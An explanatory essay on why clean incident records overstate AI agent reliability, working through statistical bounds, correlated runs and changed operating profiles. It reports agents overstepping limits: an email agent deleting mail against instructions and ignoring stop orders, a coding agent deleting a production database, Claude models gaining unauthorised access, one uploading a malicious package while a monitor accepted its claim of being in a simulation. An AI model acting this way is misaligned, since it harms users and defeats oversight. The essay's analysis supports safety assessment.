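# Why incident-free deployment records can mislead about AI agent safety

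## How a clean record can arise without a reliable agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. People commonly start an agent on small or closely watched tasks and give it more freedom once it has run for a while without trouble. They are treating its clean record as evidence of reliability, which it sometimes is. But an agent can also go months without an incident because its tasks were easy, a reviewer or filter stopped its mistakes, the mistakes were easy to undo, or nobody noticed them.

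Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into this problem in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort email. She had tried the workflow safely on a test inbox for weeks before pointing the agent at her real one, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting anyway. Yue sent three orders to stop from her phone within about two minutes, but the agent kept issuing delete commands until she reached the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent, in an apology that Landymore quotes in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just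 Made a Mistake*, put it at "hundreds of emails".

Yue blamed compaction. A language-model agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so when a session exceeds the limit, the software condenses the earlier part. The real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the condensed version no longer contained the instruction to wait. This is one user's diagnosis and may be incomplete. Yue had also gone through the agent's settings beforehand to delete every instruction to "be proactive", and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one. She said she "got overconfident" because the workflow had been working for weeks. Those weeks were evidence only of how the agent handled a small inbox of unimportant mail.

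### Terms

A permission is an action the agent may take or a resource it may use, with or without a person's approval each time. Yue's agent was allowed to delete mail only with her approval, but this condition was enforced only by a sentence in its instructions, and the mail account accepted deletions she hadn't approved. Such loose permissions cause much of the recorded damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which reruns published agent failures, counted 72 cases with real-world harm and traced 23 of them to a wrong target and 21 to unchecked authority.

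An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or broke its authorisation, and which somebody noticed and recorded. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the OECD's 2024 definition, which requires only that an event involving an AI system led to harm. The recording condition matters here because a track record contains only what somebody wrote down. A near miss is a hazardous action that the agent attempted but that a safeguard blocked, someone reversed, or luck made harmless. If Yue's first message had stopped the agent before it deleted any mail, the event would have been a near miss, and she probably wouldn't have posted about it publicly.

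In a sheltered setting, easy tasks, limited access, reversible actions or human review keep an agent's errors from becoming incidents. Many agents work in such settings. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman in February 2026 that most successful agents still needed frequent human check-ins or worked on tightly bounded tasks. How sheltered an agent is varies widely between products and is often hard to tell from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine.

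Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, and it is the denominator of an incident rate. An agent that can only read mail has no exposure to deletion incidents, however long it runs. Public collections of agent failures lack this denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events but does not estimate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many agent runs there were in total.

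A hazard class is a group of tasks or actions with a similar chance and severity of harm, such as irreversible actions that nobody supervises. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Grouping is necessary because an average over all tasks hides the catastrophic ones. The operating profile is the mix of tasks and conditions an agent meets, including how often each occurs. Yue kept the agent and the instruction the same and changed the operating profile.

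### Five factors behind one number

A hazardous action has to pass through several stages before it appears in anyone's record. Multiplying along those stages gives the number of incidents to expect:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × chance of a hazardous action × chance that safeguards miss it × chance that it does harm × chance that someone notices and records the harm

Each chance is conditional on the stage before it. For example, the chance that safeguards miss an action is the share of hazardous actions taken that get past them. "Harm" here includes a breach of authorisation. With these definitions, the formula is true by definition for any agent. When tasks differ in kind, it applies to each hazard class separately, and the results are added: E = Σ Nᵢ · aᵢ · mᵢ · dᵢ · rᵢ, where Nᵢ is the exposure in class i, and aᵢ, mᵢ, dᵢ and rᵢ are the chances of action, miss, damage and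 record in that class.

An example with invented numbers shows how little we can learn from the final incident count. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and takes a hazardous action in 1 of every 100. Safeguards miss half of these actions, half of the missed ones cause harm, and people record 80 percent of the harmful ones. The record should then contain about 20 incidents. The table shows the effect of dividing one factor at a time by 100 while holding the others constant.

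| Factor divided by 100 | Hazardous actions | Missed by safeguards | Harmful | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Exposure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a hazardous action | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Chance that safeguards miss it | 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it does harm | 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Chance that someone records it | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |

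Each of the five altered cases has an expected 0.2 recorded incidents, so each produces a clean record about 82 percent of the time. In the case with poor recording, 25 harmful events still occur. Of the factors that determine the number of recorded incidents, only the chance of a hazardous action is a property of the agent.

Even that chance describes the agent only under given conditions. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) uses a similar product with fewer factors. The chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given attempt equals the chance that it tries to, times the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Bouke warns that the two factors don't cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because what an agent tries depends on the tools within reach, the feedback it gets and whether something blocked it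 earlier. The inbox case is consistent with this warning, since the larger inbox raised the chance of a hazardous action although the agent was the same.

Safeguards can hide how often agents attempt prohibited actions. Bouke cites one study in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and completed them in 41 percent, and another in which 23 of 25 runs contained a prohibited attempt but only 3 succeeded. A log of completed violations would make the agents in the second study look fairly well behaved. In a third experiment, 840 runs produced no unauthorised tool calls, but the test software blocked the prohibited tools. Bouke argues that no violation could have appeared under that condition, whatever the agent was inclined to do. The same agents probed the rules more often when they reasoned at maximum effort, but a count of violations would not include this probing.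 The 22 incident reports that Bouke audited also omit the number of blocked attempts before the one that worked.

Whether a missed action does harm depends largely on what it affects. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes. The same command run on a disposable copy would have done no harm. Similarly, a wrong deletion in Yue's test inbox would have removed mail she did not need.

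Somebody also has to notice an incident before it enters the record. The AI developer Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the real internet, and in July 2026 disclosed three in which they had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. For seven months that model's test record looked cleaner than it was. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring, but few operators have the resources for a search on that scale. OpenAI had a similar delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company learned of three June incidents only in August or September.

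An agent can also complete a task while violating a safety policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a test of web agents that had to follow a written safety policy, in which nearly 40 percent of the successfully completed tasks involved a violation. Anyone who checked only whether the tasks were completed would have missed these violations. Even when an incident reaches a public database, the entry may not show which factor failed, because reporting is voluntary and usually omits sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

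The factors are also correlated, so it is risky to measure each one in a different setting and multiply the results. In Yue's case a single event, the compaction, plausibly made the agent more likely to delete mail and removed the only safeguard against it. Anthropic found a subtler link when it ran new monitoring software over the old transcripts. One monitor missed the worst case, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had written emphatically in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

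### Ten thousand tasks without an incident

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 tasks and its operator does not know its true incident rates. On 9,900 sheltered tasks, the rate was 1 incident per 100,000 tasks. The other 100 tasks were open, meaning that nothing stopped errors from becoming incidents, and their rate was 1 per 200. The expected number of incidents is 9,900 ÷ 100,000 = 0.099 from the sheltered tasks and 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 from the open ones, or about 0.6 in total. If tasks are independent, the probability of no incidents is (1 − 1/100,000)^9,900 × (1 − 1/200)^100, which is roughly 0.91 × 0.61, or 0.55, so the operator is slightly more likely than not to see a clean record.

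The operator is encouraged and splits the next 10,000 tasks evenly between the two settings. The expected number of incidents is 0.05 for the 5,000 sheltered tasks and 25 for the 5,000 open ones. The expected total rises about 42-fold, even though the agent, the settings and the incident rate in each setting have not changed.

The total of 10,000 tasks is misleading because the open tasks, 1 percent of the work, accounted for about 83 percent of the expected incidents. For its decision, the operator effectively had a record of only 100 tasks, and 100 tasks without an incident don't rule out a much higher true rate. If the incident rate on open tasks had been twice as high, at 1 per 100, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of no incidents in the full record. Reweighting the record to match the new mix of tasks would have exposed the problem, if the operator had logged the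 two kinds of task separately.

### What the record does show

A clean record still shows that the whole arrangement of agent, tasks and safeguards has worked so far, at least as far as anyone has noticed. Kumar and colleagues write that "agent failures are system failures", products of model behaviour combined with credentials, tool access and delegated authority, and the same is true of successes. If a company's agent has drafted replies for a year under human review, and the company intends to keep the agent, the tasks and the review as they are, the record is evidence about the arrangement it plans to continue. The company has little reason to care which factor kept incidents down. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that even a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", the range of conditions it is fit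 for.

A clean record becomes a problem when someone uses it to justify changing how the agent is deployed. Removing the approval step makes safeguards more likely to miss a hazardous action. Giving the agent access to live data makes harm more likely, and giving it more autonomy often means that fewer people are watching, so more incidents go unrecorded. The only protection that carries over to the new setting is the agent's own low chance of taking hazardous actions, and given Yue's experience, even that needs to be checked there.

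An arrangement can also change by accident. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

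## What zero incidents can prove when conditions stay the same

If the agent, its tasks, its permissions and its safeguards all stay the same, and every incident is recorded, then a record with no incidents limits how high the incident rate can plausibly be. If the tasks are also independent of one another, that limit depends only on the number of tasks.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an incident on any one task. Independence means that an incident on one task doesn't change the chance on the next, so the probability that n tasks all pass without an incident is (1 − p)^n. A clean record becomes more surprising as p grows, and statisticians conventionally reject any p that would have given the record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that survives solves

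(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This upper bound on the incident rate at 95 percent confidence is called the rule of three. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the formal version of the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

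The more harm an incident could do, the lower the bound needs to be. The tolerable incident rate is the average loss the operator will accept per task, divided by the harm from one incident. The last column below is calculated for an operator who accepts an average loss of 10 cents per task.

| Tasks without an incident | Upper bound on incident rate | Incidents in the next million tasks at that rate | Largest tolerable harm per incident |
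|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | about 3,000 | $33 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 | $3,300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | $100,000 |

If an incident could cost $10 million, the tolerable rate would be 1 in 100 million, and the operator would need about 300 million incident-free tasks. The operator in the earlier example had only 100 open tasks, so they could rule out incident rates above about 3 percent, six times the true rate.

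Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the same formula to agent permissions. Their company, Pheo, sells software that allows or blocks an agent's commands. They criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. The chance that the next action fails is about 8 percent if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start; 25.9 percent is the upper limit on the failure rate.

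Taneja and Weber propose lower failure tolerances for actions whose failures would be more severe. An agent would need 29 clean approvals in a row to qualify for editing documentation at a tolerance of 10 percent, 59 for shell commands at 5 percent, and 149 for changes to business logic at 2 percent. Some actions, such as deleting a code repository, would never qualify, because a clean record doesn't make them recoverable. Reviewers would have to check more actions than these minimums, because every rejection resets the count. An agent whose true failure rate equals the tolerance would need an average of 202, 392 and 965 approval decisions for these three kinds of action.

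Each bound also applies to a single action. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions is 99.3 percent. An operator with a limit on incidents per quarter should therefore use it to calculate the highest acceptable failure rate per action.

A clean record is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates this for a safety test of 520 prompts. If the harm rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3.

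### Even odds of another clean stretch

An operator may care less about a bound on the rate than about the chance of getting through the next year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived that chance for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate λ, so that the probability of no failure in t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). As a very weak prior, meaning the belief held before seeing any evidence, they gave every value of λ equal weight. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

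P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a year without failure gives even odds of another and about a 9 percent chance of ten more. The density also puts 95 percent of the belief below 3/t₀, which reproduces the rule of three.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was built. So they worked backwards from a requirement. Suppose a program must have a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and it has passed a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples of a prior that would justify accepting the program, the assessor already gives it a 45.8 percent chance before the test. The test raises this to 50 percent, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the assessor already believed.

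This matters most for what Littlewood and Strigini call ultra-high dependability. Civil aircraft rules at the time called for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. With the flat prior, a system would have to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built such a system, nobody would know until after a great deal of use, and that better statistics wouldn't help because the evidence is too scarce. They recommended designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be that reliable. For example, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

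Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years in testing before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found the basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment, and about whether it detected every failure, now limited what those tests could establish. They said they would now give more weight to how confident an assessor is in a claim, and to the probability that software has no faults at all. They also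 said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, although some readers had assumed they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the data contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that forcing assessors to choose one adds undefended assumptions. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors instead state only a few beliefs and assume the worst case consistent with them.

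Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed the idea partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its protection software failed at most once in 10,000 demands, so the regulators accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Part of the informal reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stronger claim made the weaker one safe to treat as true. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when such reasoning is sound. Their method works as follows:

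1. The assessor states a belief they can defend, such as 99 percent confidence that the software fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands.
2. Many complete priors fit that statement. The assessor keeps all of them as candidates.
3. The assessor finds the candidate that gives the worst answer to the question at hand, here the chance of failure on the next demand. Before any testing, this prior puts 99 percent of the belief at exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1 percent on certain failure. The chance of failure is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105.
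4. After testing, the assessor updates the candidates by Bayes' theorem and looks for the worst one again. Fifty clean demands rule out certain failure. The worst prior now puts the 1 percent at a failure rate of about 1 in 50, which is low enough to have a fair chance of surviving the test and high enough to matter. The chance of failure on the next demand drops to 0.000573.

Fifty clean demands thus remove most of the penalty for the assessor's 1 percent doubt. But no clean record, however long, can bring the result below 0.0005, because the worst prior gives no probability to any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the assessor gives even a small probability to the software having no faults. They think experts could more easily defend that belief about a very simple program than a precise, tiny failure rate for a complex one.

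The prior that is worst for a claim about the next demand may not be worst for a claim about the next thousand, so an assessor has to search for the worst prior again for each claim.

### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations treat runs as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that assumption. In the paper's model, a failure can make another failure on the next run more likely than usual. When it does, runs are positively correlated, and both failures and successes come in streaks.

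Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding target ε. Let b be the looser bound that they need to establish, and φ their belief that runs are positively correlated. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence in the bound after n clean runs is approximately

c(n) = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−bn) + φ]

The table uses the figures from Salako and Zhao's baseline example, in which the assessor is 75 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 and needs to show that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The 5 percent belief in correlation is invented. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75 percent confident that the software has no faults.

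| Clean runs | Independence assumed | 5 percent belief in correlation | Same, but possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

In the third column, confidence rises at first and then collapses, even though no incident has occurred, because the clean record has competing explanations. One is a good system that fails independently once in 100,000 runs on average. It would probably get through 30,000 runs without a failure, but it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million. Another is a system that misses the required bound, with runs so strongly correlated that they either all fail or all succeed. If the chance that they all fail is just above 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean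 record is about 99.99 percent, whether there are ten runs or ten million. As the record grows, the first explanation therefore becomes steadily less likely relative to the second.

Salako and Zhao give ordinary reasons why results might be perfectly correlated, so that a record stays clean regardless of the failure rate. The test cases may all be easy, the procedure that generates them may never reach the inputs on which the software fails, or the checker may miss failures. More runs of the same kind can't rule these out, so the assessor needs other evidence, for example that the checker would have caught a failure.

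The collapse is a worst-case result. The method places the whole 75 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000, and confidence would fall later if an assessor could justify putting some of it on much lower rates. The result is best read as a warning about how much the claim depends on independence. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99 percent bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if runs are independent, but assigning a probability of only 0.35 percent to positive correlation between runs raises that bound to 1 in 10.

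Software that may have no faults is an exception. A fault-free program passes any number of runs, so a clean record never makes it less likely that the program is fault-free, and confidence levels off at about θ/(θ + φ). Salako and Zhao apply this to simple reactor protection systems but argue that it doesn't apply to driverless cars, because they depend on imperfect machine learning. It doesn't apply to language-model agents for the same reason. A short piece of ordinary code that blocks deletions might be fault-free, which is one reason to assess the safeguard separately from the agent.

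A record with a few failures can also support more confidence than a record with none. If runs were perfectly correlated, they would all succeed or all fail, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. If a long stretch without failures follows, the most likely remaining explanation is a low failure rate, and worst-case confidence can approach certainty.

If the failures are isolated, this works only when the assessor's belief in positive correlation is smaller than θ. If some failures come back to back, it works only when the assessor's belief in negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, is smaller than θ. Otherwise, worst-case confidence stays at zero however many successes follow. With back-to-back failures, a strong belief in positive correlation also keeps worst-case confidence close to zero. Each additional failure greatly increases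 the number of clean runs needed, so an operator has no reason to want incidents.

The model is simple. It treats all failures as equally serious, and it assumes that the kind of correlation never changes.

### Why an agent's runs are correlated

Operators of AI agents have good reason to doubt that runs are independent. Copies of an agent usually share one model and one set of standing instructions, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Running 10,000 copies for an hour therefore gives less information than running 10,000 unrelated programs for an hour. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies correlation among runs launched together as the most plausible way agent tests violate the independence assumption. Such runs share infrastructure, and a model with little randomness in its output tends to repeat itself.

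Repeated tasks add to the problem. Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size:

effective runs = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of runs, m is the number of repeats of each task, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of those repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The divisor is called the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing with 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks, found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used five repeats of 15 tasks, confidence intervals that ignored the repetition were about 1.5 times too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one language model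 gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

These studies measured success rates and ratings, and rare incidents may behave differently, but the formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation can raise the upper bound. Suppose an agent's 100,000 clean runs are 100 repeats each of 1,000 tasks, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of runs is about 2,000, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 33,000 to roughly 1 in 660. The operator can't estimate ρ from the clean record, because correlated and independent runs look the same when every outcome is the same. The estimate has to come from near misses, test failures or similar agents.

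A bound on the average can also mislead when a hidden factor affects every attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose each step succeeds 1 percent of the time. An agent then completes two steps in a row once in 10,000 tries if the steps are independent, but once in 100 if one hidden condition decides both.

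They also show that the same clean record can support very different claims. In their example, an agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four steps, and the evaluator wants 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts in deployment, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

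A published zero is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer explains how it counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs on a single task, while Google reported giving its Gemini model between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Neither count can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A reported 0 percent with no denominator may also be a small nonzero rate that was rounded down.

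### Whether an update restarts the count

The formulas also assume that p stays the same. A new model has its own p, so the formulas, taken literally, require the count to restart at zero. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about bug fixes. A fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The only way they saw to become confident in the fix was to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

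Discarding the old record wastes information if the new version closely resembles the old one. Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise for driverless cars. They treat a thoroughly retrained component as a change of failure rate, and ask the assessor to state how the old and new rates are related. For example, suppose an operator is 95 percent confident that the old agent's incident rate was below 1 in 33,000, and 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 5 percent and 10 percent doubts add up, which leaves 85 percent confidence that the new rate is below 1 in 33,000. The operator has to justify the 90 percent with something other than the old record.

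A change of model is one event that raises this question. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other physical AI systems, also lists fine-tuning, new tools, new tasks and users, and changes in what the system is authorized to do. It recommends identifying which safety claims each change affects. A minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system.

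Frequent updates can make even modest claims impossible to support. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day needs 100 days to complete the 100,000 incident-free tasks in the first table. If its provider replaces the model every three months and the count restarts each time, no version will reach that total.

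## Applying a sheltered record to less protected work

The operator has completed 10,000 tasks without an incident, only 100 of them open, and plans to split the next 10,000 evenly between sheltered and open work. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the incident rate for the whole record is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percent. If the operator applied that bound to the new mix, it would plan for at most 3 incidents when it should expect 25. The bound holds only for the old mix of sheltered and open tasks. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, called this one of the main problems with reliability testing.

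### Reweighting by operating profile

If the incident rate within each hazard class stays the same, the new overall rate depends only on the new mix:

new rate = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the new work that falls in class i, and pᵢ is the incident rate in that class. With the true rates from the example, the new rate is 0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.005, or about 1 in 400. But the operator doesn't know the true rates and has to work from the rates that the clean record rules out.

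Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived the bound for this situation. If the agent did nᵢ tasks in class i, the expected number of incidents was Σ nᵢpᵢ, and the chance of a clean record was about e raised to minus that number. The chance falls below 5 percent once the expected number passes 3. So the record rules out any combination of class rates that would have produced more than 3 expected incidents, but those 3 could all have come from one class. The worst case puts them in the class that the new mix enlarges most, which gives

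upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest wᵢ/nᵢ

For open tasks, wᵢ/nᵢ is 0.5/100, so the bound is 1.5 percent. This is fifty times the pooled figure because open tasks have grown from 1 percent of the work to 50 percent. An incident-free record of only 200 tasks in the new mix, 100 open and 100 sheltered, would give the same bound, so the other 9,800 sheltered tasks don't lower it.

| Open tasks among 10,000 clean ones | Equivalent tasks of an even mix | Upper bound for an even mix |
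|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 20 | about 13% |
| 0 | 0 | about 50% |

Bishop and Povyakalo had nuclear protection systems in mind, and for those the remedy takes little extra testing. Their example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, with only 6 in the smallest. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent if real use matches the tests, but 4 percent if the smallest class makes up 10.2 percent of real use instead of 0.2 percent. Adding 300 tests to that class, a tenth more testing, keeps the bound close to 0.2 percent whichever class's share of real use grows by ten percentage points.

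The same remedy is riskier for the agent's operator, because errors on open tasks have consequences, while a simulated reactor emergency harms nobody. The operator would need 4,900 more open tasks without an incident to bring the bound for an even mix back down to 0.03 percent. At the true rate of 1 in 200, the operator would probably settle the question within a few hundred tasks, but only by having an incident. Running the tasks on copies of the real systems would provide the evidence without the harm, provided the copies are realistic enough to belong to the same hazard class.

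Reweighting also depends on how the operator defines the classes. If staff let the agent issue refunds unsupervised only when the sums were small and the customers familiar, "unsupervised refunds" is too broad a class. Its rate will rise once the agent gets the difficult refunds, and the formula won't show this because it assumes each class keeps its rate.

### Hazard classes with no record

The last row of the table matters most often. If the agent has never done an open task, the data can't rule out that every open task would fail, so the bound for an even mix is the open share of the work. Comparing levels of autonomy therefore requires positivity, meaning that the operator has observed every hazard class of interest at each level being compared. Positivity can be met with too few observations to be useful, since three open tasks without an incident rule out only incident rates above 63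 percent.

Wider permissions tend to violate positivity because they create new classes. An agent may have made 100,000 deletions with a person approving each one. If the company removes the approval step, the work looks the same, but the company has no record of how the agent handles deletions without approval. Summer Yue's weeks with a test inbox left a similar gap, since her account suggests no session there grew long enough to trigger compaction.

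Records collected under safeguards contain some information about what would happen without them, but it is hard to extract. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain why in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, using a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the car's later data show whether that was right. If it brakes, the braking changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other drivers might have reacted, and the answer depends on the model they use.

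An agent's approval log has the same gap. When a reviewer refuses a deletion, the log records the refusal but not what the deletion would have destroyed. Operators of software agents can often find this out more easily than car makers can, by running the refused command on a copy of the files. If they can't do that, they can count every refused hazardous action as an incident. If reviewers refused 40 dangerous deletions in 10,000 tasks without an incident, a first estimate of the incident rate without reviewers is 0.4 percent, not zero. This estimate is still too low if reviewers missed other hazardous actions, or if the agent behaves worse when nobody checks.

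Salako and Muhammad also calculated the effect of logging the monitor's failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. If there are no failures, the missing detail doesn't change how much evidence an assessor needs. After a single failure, it can make a large difference. In one case, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion further clean decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who didn't know. Under weaker starting beliefs, no number was enough. This is because if a good monitor would almost never make one type of error, seeing that error even once suggests that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who doesn't know the type can't draw this conclusion and ends up too confident. A log of "blocked actions" that mixes dangerous attempts with false alarms can lead to the same overconfidence once something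 goes wrong.

### Borrowing evidence from the old setting

When the new setting has little or no record, an assessor can use the old setting's record only by making an assumption about how the two settings are related. The assessor can then use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case consistent with a few stated beliefs, to calculate how much that assumption strengthens the case for safety in the new setting.

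Zhao and colleagues applied it to a company that wants to take its self-driving cars from one city to another. Before any road tests, the company is 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as humans there. How far they must drive in the second city to support the same claim depends on how sure the company is that the second city is no more dangerous:

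| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If that confidence is 10 percent or less, the worst-case result is zero, however far the cars drive. The 170 million miles is more than the 69 million that the first city needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that this apparent paradox arises because the company started with a strong belief about safety in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that the second is probably no worse.

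Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a paper from August, give the assessor a direct belief about the new setting as well. Their example is a self-driving car that has worked through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. They count traffic scenarios instead of miles. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and starts with three beliefs:

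- 80 percent confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios
- 80 percent confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios
- 90 percent confidence that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter rate, because difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving

Given clean winter and summer records, their theorem gives the lowest confidence in the summer claim under any joint prior for the two failure rates that fits these beliefs. They report that with 200 clean summer scenarios, this confidence rises from 84.4 percent without winter evidence to 89.9 percent with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, then levels off. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

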